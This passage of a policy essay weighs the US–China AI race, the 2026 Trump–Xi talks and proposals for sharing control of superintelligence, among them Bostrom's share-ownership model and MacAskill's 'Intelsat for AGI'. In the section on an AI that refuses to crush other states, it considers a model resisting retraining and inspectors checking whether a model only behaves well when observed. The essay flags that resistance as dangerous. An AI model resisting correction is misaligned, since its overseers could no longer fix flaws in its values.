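| United States races | 9, 0 | 3, 3 |

Racing is better whatever the other country does. A country that races gets 9 instead of 7 if the other holds back, and 3 instead of 0 if the other races. Both countries therefore race and get 3, although both would have got 7 by holding back. Many supporters of racing see the situation as this kind of prisoner's dilemma.

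Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers restraint as long as the other restrains itself too. In this example, that is true once a country racing alone has more than a 30% chance of catastrophe, because its payoff then falls below the 7 it would get from mutual restraint. Their illustration gives each country 10 for mutual restraint and gives 2 to a country that races alone (reading the column player's number first, as their text requires). With their payoffs, restraint is worthwhile if the chance that the rival will restrain itself is more than one in nine. But this result depends on assuming that winning alone is worth a fifth as much as mutual restraint, which an official confident about safety would reject.

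Inspections can have a similar effect without changing anyone's mind about safety. Suppose they catch a secret project 60% of the time, early enough for the other country to start racing too. Cheating is then worth 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.4, which is less than 7. The last column of the next table shows how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before it should hold back too.

| Case | One races alone (racer, other) | Both race | Trust needed |
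|---|---|---|---|
| 10% risk alone, no inspections | 9, 0 | 3, 3 | No amount is enough |
| 50% risk alone and 60% if both race, no inspections | 5, 0 | 2, 2 | 50% |
| 10% risk alone, inspections catch 60% | 5.4, 1.8 | 3, 3 | 43% |
| 10% risk alone, inspections catch 90% | 3.6, 2.7 | 3, 3 | 8% |

If the United States would win 80% of the two-sided races that avoided catastrophe, though, an open race would be worth 4.8 to it and 1.2 to China. Inspections would then have to catch about 48% of secret projects to deter the United States from cheating, but only 26% to deter China. The country that is ahead needs closer inspection because it loses less if inspectors catch it cheating.

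Inspectors who can confirm that a country is keeping an agreement may also learn its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this risk is manageable for superintelligence, since a project would need enormous data centres that look different from civilian ones and could stay separate from military systems. That looks less certain in 2026, because the companies that sell ordinary AI products are also automating their own research. An inspector might therefore have to find out what a data centre is computing, not just how big it is. Tracing chips, as *AI 2040* proposes, would not solve this problem, because a chip's location doesn't reveal its use.

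### How China describes the race

China has publicly opposed control of AI by one country or a small group. In October 2023 Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which supports every country's right to develop AI and opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, which China offered to host in Shanghai. These proposals suit a country that is behind and under export controls, so they are weak evidence of what China would do if it were ahead.

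Beijing also wants other countries to use Chinese AI. CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute* describes a major speech in which Xi set out a plan for China to become the world's main AI provider. It compares the plan to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Asia Society argues that the United States is running an arms race while China increasingly competes to spread its technology. Mazarr says most reports find that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and see no moment of defeat approaching.

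If China is not acting as though the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, then one assumption behind both MAIM and the Manhattan trap does not yet hold. But the United States would then have less reason to race as well. An openly declared American project could change China's view, since Beijing would take it as a sign that Washington believed in such an advantage and intended to gain it.

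Some Chinese views are already changing. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers describe. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay saying that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, judged that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language about the risk.

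The *Qiushi* essay did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Chinese companies are still pursuing the technology the essay raised concerns about. The AI company Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese developers now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

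### The Trump–Xi talks of 2026

When Xi visited the United States in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes their first AI dialogue that month, although officials had also discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time of the September dialogue.

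Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese government's English record, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Zhao, 2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination on AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The fuller Chinese-language record from the state news agency Xinhua, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence".

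The American account comes from remarks to journalists the next day. Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs quotes him. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

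| Subject | Chinese records | American statements |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guardrails | No mention, though Xi calls for coordination on safety | Trump says the two leaders agreed to have some |
| Military AI | No mention | Bessent says both agreed that humans must be involved |
| "Super intelligence" | Trump proposes cooperation, in the Chinese-language version only | The White House said in September that both leaders had agreed to use this term for AI |

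The first two differences matter more than the third. Xi's statement is a proposal about AI in general, while Trump and Bessent describe agreements that already exist. The American side may have overstated what happened, or the Chinese records may have left out something the leaders discussed. Trump's "super intelligence" probably just means AI, since CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House decided to use "super intelligence" in place of "AI". The Chinese records are not evidence of an American offer to build superintelligence together.

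The reported understanding on military AI is broader than the November 2024 one, in which Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the new understanding would work. *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (Ordoñez, 2026) found little of substance in Trump's press conference. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reported that Trump had rejected global regulation of AI.

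The guardrails would do little to change the payoffs above unless they came with inspections, and neither government has announced any. The incident channel could be useful sooner. If a large Chinese training run failed for no clear reason, officials in Beijing could use the channel to contact American officials while they decided whether the cause was an engineer's mistake or American sabotage.

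## Could outsiders be protected while the project stays in one country?

The guardrails that Trump and Xi discussed concern the two leading powers and would do little for anyone else. Some proposals are meant to help other countries while keeping the project in the United States. The proposals are to sell foreigners a share of the project, build its AI to leave other states alone, or give outsiders money and access to the technology.

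Any promise to protect outsiders faces the problem of credible commitment. Outsiders have little reason to trust a promise if the country making it will later be strong enough to break it safely. Suppose the United States would gain 10 today by cutting off its allies but lose 30 because they would stop supplying memory and chipmaking machines. It will keep its promise. If superintelligence later raises the gain to 50 and cuts the loss to 5, the United States will no longer have a selfish reason to keep it, and the allies can foresee this. A useful protection therefore has to make breaking the promise physically difficult, or harmful to the United States even after it has won.

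### Open Global Investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that companies build AGI and that people all over the world own shares in them. The model has five elements:

1. The companies encourage wide international shareholding.
2. Legal and practical barriers reduce the risk that a government will seize them.
3. The companies strengthen their own governance, for example with more frequent board meetings and better internal oversight.
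4. They work within the host government's rules for responsible AI, or in partnership with it.
5. Countries add whatever international agreements are desirable and feasible.

Bostrom thinks the present situation already roughly matches this proposal. When he wrote in mid-2025, anyone with a brokerage account could buy shares in Alphabet or Meta, although insiders controlled both companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private. In practice, the proposal is partly a case for listing more AI companies on stock exchanges and partly a case against nationalising them.

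The host country could have one leading company or several. If there were one, the government might subsidise it, restrict its competitors' access to chips and let it buy those competitors without antitrust challenges. Having several companies is closer to the current situation. Bostrom doesn't choose between the two, since the better option depends on whether racing or a monopoly is the greater danger.

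The host country need not be the United States. One reader objected that investors could hardly rely on property rights in China. Bostrom replied that a Chinese version of the project would, by definition, be one where investors could rely on those rights. This leaves open whether China could offer them.

### What a foreign shareholder gets

A company can separate the right to profits from the right to vote. In Bostrom's example, Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares ten and Class C shares 1,000. Anyone in the world might buy Class A, while only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy the others, and founders would hold some of Class C. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration and would like both profits and votes to be widely spread. But they show how little control a large stake can bring. The division of the company in this table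 is an assumption:

| Class | Votes per share | Share of profits | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 90% | 7.6% |
| B | 10 | 9% | 7.6% |
| C | 1,000 | 1% | 84.7% |

Foreigners who owned every Class A share would receive 90% of the profits and cast less than 8% of the votes.

Even a majority of the votes would give foreign shareholders power only over the company. The US government could still forbid the company to sell a model, stop it from developing a stronger one or restrict its exports. Foreign shareholders cannot vote for Congress and have no authority over the army. Under the June 2026 export order, a French shareholder in Anthropic would have kept her shares but lost access to Fable along with everyone else.

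Foreign governments could also regulate the company's products in their own countries, sue in American courts if the company had a legal duty to the public and neglected it, and, as a last resort, seize data centres on their own soil.

Bostrom sees an advantage in what he calls a dual veto, because a dangerous project would need approval from both the company and the host government. But both are in the host country, and foreigners could influence only the company's decision, as shareholders. That influence might also shrink as AI became more important to the military. Bostrom notes that American officials can already cap foreign ownership of defence companies and restrict foreign investors' votes and access to information. He also thinks a fast-moving technology would need tighter supervision. That supervision could leave shareholders with even less to decide.

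### Shares compared with a government project

Bostrom compares his model with the precedents of the Manhattan Project, CERN and Intelsat. CERN is a European physics laboratory that several governments run together. Intelsat was a satellite consortium whose member states voted largely according to how much they invested in and used the system.

| Model for AGI | Who would own it | What foreigners would get | Bostrom's main objections |
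|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | One government | Nothing by right | It excludes 95.8% of humanity and concentrates power in the security services |
| CERN | Several governments | A say through their own government | It would be slow, expensive and hard to keep secure |
| Intelsat | Governments, roughly in proportion to investment | Returns and votes through their own government | It needs a treaty and a great deal of public money |
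| Open Global Investment | Public and private shareholders | Income and some votes, if they can afford shares | Wealth is unequal, and the host might seize the company |

He concedes that other countries might find an Intelsat-style body more dignified than a foreign corporation, and that it could spare them American taxes on their profits. He argues for the corporation mainly because it could start immediately and incumbents would accept it. Its investors would also include influential people in many countries, who would lose money if a government confiscated or sabotaged it.

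An obvious objection to ownership through the stock market is that wealth is unequal. Bostrom responds that, as measured by the Gini coefficient, worldwide share ownership is still more equal than ownership of a nationalised American project would be. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, and at 0.96 for a nationalised project in which every American had an equal stake and no foreigner had any.

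The result reverses if we measure how concentrated ownership is among individuals. The richest 1% of people own almost half the world's wealth, and ownership of company shares is even more concentrated. The nationalised project would give equal stakes to all Americans, who are 4.2% of humanity, so no 1% of the world's people could hold more than about 24% of it (1 ÷ 4.2). The stock market reaches more countries but gives more to the very rich, and a farmer in Bangladesh with no savings gets nothing directly from either.

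Bostrom replies that his model should be compared with realistic alternatives, under which poor people would probably have even less influence. Governments, pension funds and charities could buy shares for them, and taxes on profits would pay for public services in many countries. This is a good answer to anyone proposing a Manhattan Project. It is weaker against a scheme that paid everyone, because a country whose government couldn't afford a meaningful number of shares would be left out of his model but would still be included in the payments.

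One reader thought it unfair to reward founders and early investors who had added to the risk of human extinction. This reader had declined to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of $1 billion to avoid adding to that risk. Bostrom was reluctant to confiscate gains made under the existing rules, but said governments could raise taxes on them, for instance by an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion. Another reader worried that executives could use a superintelligence to benefit themselves at the shareholders' expense. Bostrom answered that officials misuse their offices too, so critics need to explain why companies would be worse.

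### Shares as protection against seizure

American law protects property better than it protects treaties. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue to enforce this. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, which leaves the other country with no remedy in American courts. For this reason, Bostrom thinks shares may be a sounder basis for international participation than an agreement between governments.

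One of his examples also shows the limits of compensation. In 1868 the United States guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there, and the army took the land in 1876–77. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that this was illegal and awarded the Sioux about $100 million, which they still refuse because they want the land back. Money might satisfy an investor who lost shares in an AI company, but a country that had bought the shares to gain some influence over superintelligence would, like the Sioux, be offered money in place of what it wanted, even if the courts worked perfectly.

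The government can also hurt foreign shareholders without taking their property. It can limit what the company may sell them or freeze their assets under emergency laws, although courts can often review a freeze.

Bostrom would therefore add physical safeguards. The company could keep some of its data centres and model weights abroad, and foreign countries could hold cryptographic keys to the machines in the United States. Those machines would run only while enough of these countries kept sending signed messages. If nine countries had keys and the machines needed messages from at least four, at least six countries would have to stop sending messages to halt the project.

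This would give outsiders real power, which shares alone don't. But the host would physically possess the locked machines and might bypass the lock or replace the chips. Keeping weights in several countries would also conflict with the single secure perimeter that supporters of a national project want. Bostrom accepts that security limits how far a company could spread its assets.

### Bargaining for access

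Allies can have some leverage over the project without owning part of it. Davidson, in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion*, argues that countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan should bargain with the United States because it needs their help to beat China. They would insist on buying the best AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces, in exchange for chips, diplomatic support and sites for data centres.

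Davidson thinks other countries might stay rich even if the project stays in the United States. AI needs factories, skilled workers, suppliers and trusted brands to create value, and most of these are outside the United States. If AI companies also undercut one another's prices, much of the profit will go to those workers and businesses. This is plausible while factories take years to build, but less so once a country with superintelligence can build its own almost as fast as it likes.

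Several of the tactics would be useful however fast AI progresses. A country can host data centres, adopt American AI so widely that cutting it off would cost the companies a lot of revenue, and invest in those companies once they go public. Davidson also makes a more drastic suggestion, that countries credibly threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. One reader feared that middle powers playing both sides would cause chaos during an intelligence explosion that would already be hard to manage. Carrying out the threat would also leave the allies dependent on China, so the US government might not believe it.

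Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment prefers contracts with AI companies to contracts with Washington. He told 80,000 Hours in June 2026, while Fable was switched off, that a country offering about a gigawatt of data centre capacity within one to two years could probably get equal market access in return. If the US government later tried to restrict that market, the company would lobby for an exemption to avoid breaking its contract. He thinks deals with governments are more fragile. For example, American negotiators brought food safety standards into talks on a technology agreement with Britain.

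Such contracts would cover less than they appear to. Leicht pointed out that equal access would not have helped against the Fable order, because Anthropic had withdrawn the model from Americans too. He thinks equal access protects countries against falling behind economically, and that access to restricted models like Mythos would depend mostly on meeting American security standards. His interviewer, Tom Reed, doubted that companies could do much if the government decided to intervene in a crisis.

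Allies would have more leverage if they acted together. *The Future's Not Set* describes a proposed coalition that would combine Dutch lithography machines, South Korean memory, Japanese chip equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise. It warns that the United States might pick off the members one by one. An ally that feared another would settle first would have a reason to take a worse deal early.

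### An AI that refuses to crush other states

Davidson thinks allies may lose their leverage as the United States pulls ahead, so he wants them to use it early to secure a more lasting protection. They would demand that American developers train superintelligence to refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become far richer than everyone else. Davidson thinks it would gain its allies' cooperation and give up little, because seizing control of them is not an important American goal.

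It would be hard to say exactly what the AI must refuse. A covert influence campaign, a crippling embargo and an order to close a Brazilian laboratory could all count as interference. If the AI refused to help enforce such an order, the United States could not use it to stop a foreign project that was about to lose control of its own system. An exception for dangerous projects would solve that problem, but American officials could then call any rival project dangerous.

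Foreign inspectors could check the commitment in several steps:

1. They would read the model specification to confirm that it contained the rule.
2. They would examine the training records and test the model, to see whether it had learned the rule or only behaved well under observation.
3. They would compare the model they had tested with the one the government was using.
4. They would account for the country's other large computing clusters, in case someone was training a replacement.

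Davidson wants allies to start now by asking to see the specifications of models the US government uses. Testing those models would require much more trust, because auditors can test more effectively with access to a model's weights and training data, which the Pentagon would be very unwilling to give foreigners.

A successful inspection would also be valid only for the day it took place. Retraining a finished model takes far less computing power than building one, so a small group with the weights could remove the rule in secret. Davidson lists five things the United States would have to be unable to do: retrain the AI, turn it off, build a stronger one, change the law, or use the army to destroy its data centres. He compares checking all this to judging "who would win this civil war". If inspectors were 90% sure that each of the five was impossible, and the five were independent, they would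 be only 59% sure (0.9⁵) that all of them were.

If the host country's own officials hold the weights and the chips, only the model itself could stop them from retraining it. A model that merely declined to help would slow them down, because people would have to do the work alone or with weaker AI, but they might still finish within weeks. A model that resisted retraining would protect foreigners much better. However, resistance to correction is also what makes a misaligned AI so dangerous, because nobody could fix a mistake the developers had made in its values.

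One reader struggled to see how the United States could hand this much power to an AI early enough to reassure its allies without being reckless. Davidson admits that permanently giving military and political power to AI might seem insane to Americans. He expects a gradual transfer at most, with no clear moment when people lose the ability to take control back.

A later version of *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion* suggests limiting the commitment to two years. This would cover an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone, after which the United States would need more chips and its suppliers would regain their leverage. A temporary commitment is much easier to accept, and a mistake in it would do less lasting damage. But if the United States used those two years to build its own chip factories, its allies would have no leverage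 left when the commitment expired.

The plan also offers little to most countries. Davidson has in mind democracies with some influence over AI, but countries such as Kenya and Bangladesh lack that leverage because they have no key supplies, such as lithography machines, to withhold. Developers could extend the refusal to cover every state with almost no extra effort, but only if the countries with leverage asked for it.

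### Money and access without votes

The host country could also keep all the decisions but share the benefits, which would cost it little if superintelligence made it extraordinarily rich. In Bostrom's example, a person with 1,000 galaxies could give everyone alive about ten solar systems by giving away 0.1% of them. On a smaller scale, the United States could tax AI profits to fund a worldwide payment, at a cost of a fraction of 1% of its GDP.

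Bostrom thinks at least one large investor is probably that generous, but he doesn't rely on it. Charities, states and philanthropists might behave differently after such an upheaval, and making everyone wealthy wouldn't satisfy people who want to be richer or more powerful than others. The prospect of a gift might also seem too unreal to calm a frightened government beforehand.

Guaranteed access to AI would let other countries earn some of the benefits themselves. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting advanced AI to their governments and economies. That strategy assumes they can get the AI, and three months later, in *Cut Off*, Leicht warned that access would soon be scarce and selective. According to Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, a handful of American firms had a two-month head start by late May.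 ORF Middle East reports that a minister in Singapore told parliament not to assume early access to every leading model. Chatham House advises countries to get written commitments to long-term access in exchange for specialised capabilities that AI companies need.

These arrangements answer different complaints:

| Arrangement | Poverty | Insecurity | Lack of voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Helps those who can buy them | Helps little | Gives some say over the company |
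| Guaranteed access | Helps countries that can put AI to use | Helps with defence, if it covers military and security models | Gives none |
| An AI that refuses to crush states | Doesn't help directly | Helps greatly, if it works | Protects self-government but gives no say over the project |
| Payments to everyone | Helps most | Doesn't help | Gives none |

Payments would do the most for the farmer in Bangladesh, because she could receive them without having savings or a government with something to trade. The refusal rule would come closest to non-domination, because it would limit what the host could do to her country. None of the four protections would let her help decide whether to build superintelligence.

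### If the host changes its mind

If the United States gained a decisive strategic advantage and a new president then decided that foreigners were getting too much, payments would be the easiest protection to remove, since the government could just cancel the next one. Access would end almost as quickly, as in June 2026, when a single letter was enough to cut it off. The AI companies' lobbying would matter less to a president who no longer needed them or their foreign data centres.

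Shares might last longer because the president would have to get past the courts, and many wealthy Americans would own the same shares. But as Bostrom acknowledges, no legal framework is immune to extraordinary political pressure, and a president with an obedient superintelligence might ignore the courts. Bostrom intends his model mainly for the period before full superintelligence. It could make that period less hostile and spread wealth more widely, but the shares are unlikely to restrain the government afterwards.

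Of these protections, only an AI that refused to crush other states might work without an outside power to enforce it. It is also the hardest to build and check, and it would fail completely if the government kept a secret copy that didn't refuse. For the next few years, allies would be unwise to give up their other leverage in return for it.

The host country would find it harder to take back what outsiders already had than to break a promise. Money already paid, factories already built, and model weights already running in a data centre in Norway would remain useful after the host changed its mind, unless it was willing to use force. Countries that bargain now should therefore prefer early deliveries to promises about the distant future. Washington would find money and factories much easier to give than weights, because a copy of the weights abroad could end the lead that the national project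 was supposed to protect.

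## Would an international project be more legitimate?

If the United States gave other countries shares, payments or guaranteed access, it would still make the decisions about superintelligence itself. An international project would give other governments votes on some of those decisions. How much this improves on control by one country depends on what those governments can achieve by voting and whether anyone can stop the strongest member from ignoring the votes.

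### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill gives the most detailed design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls the design "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite consortium. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats Intelsat as proof that several governments can build a strategically important technology together.

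The project would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out, although it makes almost all leading AI chips, because he hopes China will join later. Taiwan and China could both buy shares as ordinary members.

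Members would agree to train the most advanced models only inside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be, so that it could get far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. Supporters of a national project make the same argument for building a lead. MacAskill accepts that the extra money would bring AGI sooner.

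A country could also stay outside and remain "in good standing" if it attacked no member and did not train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in a training run) without permission. It would receive restricted access to the project's models, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty. The project would cut all other countries out of AI-related trade, so a poor country could refuse the terms only at great cost.

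Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. This should let the project move faster and make the plan easier for the US government to accept.

### What the votes could do

Votes would follow ownership. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them, an average of about 1.9% each. Another 10% would be for countries in good standing, half of it split equally and half by population. Non-founding members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

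Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States would win them even if every other voter objected. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. Several things follow:

- The United States can block any major decision, because everyone else together has only 48%.
- Any four founders can also block one, because only five would be left to agree.
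- The United States and five average founders pass the founders' test but have only about 61% of the votes, so they need about five more points from somewhere.
- All nine founders together have 67% and can overrule the rest of the world. Everyone else has 33%, which is a third of a percentage point too little to block them.

The list of major decisions in the draft treaty includes the choice of developer, limits on the model specification, the release of model weights and changes to the treaty. Foreign governments would therefore have a real check on attempts to make the AI loyal to one country. However, the list does not explicitly cover how the project's staff use a model before deploying it, and that use could matter more than anything else during an intelligence explosion.

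The draft treaty is also weaker than the proposal it accompanies. It requires two-thirds of the votes for a major decision but omits the founders' test, which would have let four founders block such a decision. Companies may own shares but cannot vote with them, and the treaty leaves unclear whether those shares count towards the total. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares were not counted, the American share would rise to 52/77, or 67.5%, just above two-thirds.

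That exact case is unlikely, since companies would have to buy at least 22 of the 23 points. But the project would sell these shares in stages, so it might start with none sold. If only issued shares counted, the United States could have two-thirds of the votes on the first day, when the project was choosing its developer and writing its first model specification.

The draft sets aside shares for countries in good standing, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. Countries that had not joined might therefore receive profits without votes.

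| Shares that carry no votes | Votes left in the count | American share | Can the United States reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52% | No |
| The 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | No |
| The 23% for sale | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Both | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

Lawyers could fix these problems in a few sentences. MacAskill presents the note as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. The most valuable fix would be to restore the founders' test, because the United States would then need the support of five other governments however the shares were counted.

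### Off-switches and split weights

A president who lost a vote might take over the data centres. MacAskill would therefore put half the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries, and give the leaders of every founding country access to off-switches. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them so that six of the nine founding countries had to cooperate to unlock them.

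He suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing. It takes two points to determine a straight line, so two people who each hold one point can work out together where the line crosses the axis, but neither can do it alone. If the key to the weights is the place where a more complicated curve, one that takes six points to determine, crosses the axis, then any six founders can find the key by combining their points, and any five learn nothing about it.

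This protects stored weights better than weights in use. A data centre needs a usable copy to run the model, and half the data centres would be in the United States. Soldiers who seized a data centre while it was running the model might not need anyone's key, unless the chips themselves kept the weights encrypted. The off-switches would then be the last defence, and American engineers could try to disconnect them.

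The newsletter version of Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes that the United States plausibly wouldn't accept shared off-switches. It offers a milder variant in which each founding member owns part of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the United States took over, the project would lose half its computing power, but the United States would keep the other half. That loss might deter a president in the early years, while the country still needed Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory chips, but less so later.

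MacAskill expects the United States to join because joining would let it share the cost, attract foreign talent and secure its supply of chips. Other countries could also threaten to withhold equipment or build a rival project. He thinks these threats would not need to be very credible, because the plan asks so little of the United States. But asking less of the United States also means protecting other countries less. He has become more hesitant about the idea, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may solve alignment. Bostrom compares governance models and finds worldwide share ownership more practical than an Intelsat-style body, especially if AGI comes soon.

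The arrangement is supposed to be temporary. Members would agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. Five years could be far too long if superintelligence followed AGI within months, and the United States could veto any amendment.

### A coalition of democracies or a global democracy?

The nine founders have about 760 million people, or 9% of humanity. MacAskill calls the membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. India has nearly twice as many people as all nine founders combined, yet its part of the reserved shares would be only about 0.9%, and Bangladesh's would be about 0.13%. Neither country would qualify for the board of governors on that basis, because a seat requires more than 1% of the investment.

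Forethought defends a coalition mainly as protection against autocracy. *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a forum version of its argument, includes a simple model. Suppose each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. If *n* leaders would have to cooperate to do it, the chance that all of them want to is 0.2ⁿ:

- one leader gives 20%
- four leaders give 0.16%
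- six leaders give 0.0064%, or about 1 in 16,000

MacAskill's voting rules provide this protection only for major decisions, where *n* is at least six. For ordinary decisions *n* is one (the American president), so the risk remains 20%. The model also assumes that leaders turn authoritarian independently. Allied countries often follow similar political trends, and a small ally might go along with a much stronger one out of fear. The chance of six leaders cooperating is therefore probably much higher than 1 in 16,000, though still lower than the chance of one leader acting alone.

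A coalition is also more feasible than a global democracy, which would require the United States to give up far more power. Forethought worries that pressing for a global democracy could provoke the United States to build AGI alone. This is a good reason to negotiate for a coalition instead, but it doesn't make the coalition fairer. The argument also depends on what the United States wants, and a country could make any demand look reasonable by threatening to leave the negotiations.

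The survey that Forethought cites as a warning against global democracy is weaker evidence than it looks. Forethought reports that 64% of people overall were open to authoritarian rule, compared with 31% in the likely coalition members. The survey's 24 countries match those in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), but Pew reports a median of 31% across all of them. The 64% is probably an average weighted by population. India has about two-fifths of the 24 countries' combined population, and 85% of Indians were open to rule by a strong leader or the military, so India alone would account for more than half of the 64%.

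Weighting by population is reasonable if the alternative is one vote per person. But the result then reflects India more than the world outside the coalition, and India has held competitive elections for decades despite these opinions. When Pew Research Center asked people what would improve their democracy, no more than 1% in any country suggested replacing it with a nondemocratic system.

*Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* reports a more relevant survey, in which Ghassim and Pauli asked more than 42,000 people in 17 countries about world government directly and randomly varied the proposal they saw. International majorities rejected world government only when the proposal didn't specify the kind of government and the researchers gave every country equal weight. The surveys ran from 2017 to 2021 and covered countries with 54% of the world's population, according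 to EJIL: Talk!'s *Public majorities worldwide support a democratic world government focused on global issues*.

Those answers concerned problems such as climate change, and people may be less enthusiastic about a world government that controls superintelligence. Still, the answers make it hard to dismiss global democracy as something the public would reject, and governments are a greater obstacle to it than the public is.

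Forethought has better objections to the usual ways of counting votes. With one vote per country, a state of 3.4 million people would have 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. With one vote per person, a country might gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens or by using artificial wombs to raise its population. Forethought would therefore fix each country's share of the vote, although it admits that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed.

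However, governments could fix the shares in proportion to today's populations instead of giving the United States 52%, or they could limit how much power any member gained from population growth. The problem of digital voters applies to a coalition as much as to the whole world, and it is a reason to write the rules carefully.

### A project without the superpowers

Middle powers could build advanced AI themselves without asking for a share in the American project. Abecassis and colleagues call them "bridge powers" and propose that they pool their computing power, researchers and data. The proposal does not specify the membership or the voting rules, but it would have governments oversee appointed managers who can act quickly.

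The share of the world's people represented would depend heavily on India. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada together have about 9%, much the same as the founding countries in MacAskill's proposal. Adding India would raise that to about 27%. The members would have chosen to take part, and outsiders could ignore the project unless it became strong enough to overrule them. It would therefore need much less authority over other countries than a project that bans everyone else from training advanced models.

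The main difficulty is catching up. The blueprint projects that the cost of a leading training run will grow 2.4-fold a year, from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. A leading cluster of chips would cost $20.6 billion by then, about as much as the EU's whole gigafactory plan. If the same trends continued to 2030, a run would cost about $38 billion and a cluster $74 billion. Rich countries could pay this together, but each would have to keep paying for years without knowing whether the project would reach the frontier.

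Abecassis and colleagues answer that the partnership would not have to match American spending, because it could rely on better methods and specialise in trustworthy AI for hospitals, governments and other customers that need reliability. They also point out that 87 of the 100 most cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who settled in America long ago, so it doesn't show how many would join the project.

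The partnership would also depend on American chips. The blueprint acknowledges this and suggests investing in the members' own chipmaking at the same time. Until that succeeded, the United States could slow the project with an export order like the one that stopped Fable in June 2026. A successful project would add another competitor to the race, which could leave everyone less time for safety.

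Even a project a few months behind the frontier would be useful, because its members would have a working alternative if Washington cut them off. MacAskill lists such a project among the threats that might persuade the United States to share control. He compares it to Airbus, the European venture that now sells more than half the world's large airliners.

### A project led by the United Nations

A UN-led project could include almost every government, and MacAskill thinks it would be more legitimate than his own plan. He rejects it because he thinks it would be less feasible, more generous to authoritarian countries and more prone to deadlock in the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. But he acknowledges that leaving China out could lead to a race or conflict, which a UN project might avoid.

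The UN does not represent people equally either. In the General Assembly, each of the 193 members has one vote, so the smallest two-thirds, with less than a tenth of the world's population, could pass a resolution. Many members are dictatorships, so their votes would add little real consent. In the Security Council, the United States could block a decision, as it could in Intelsat for AGI, but so could Britain, France, Russia and China.

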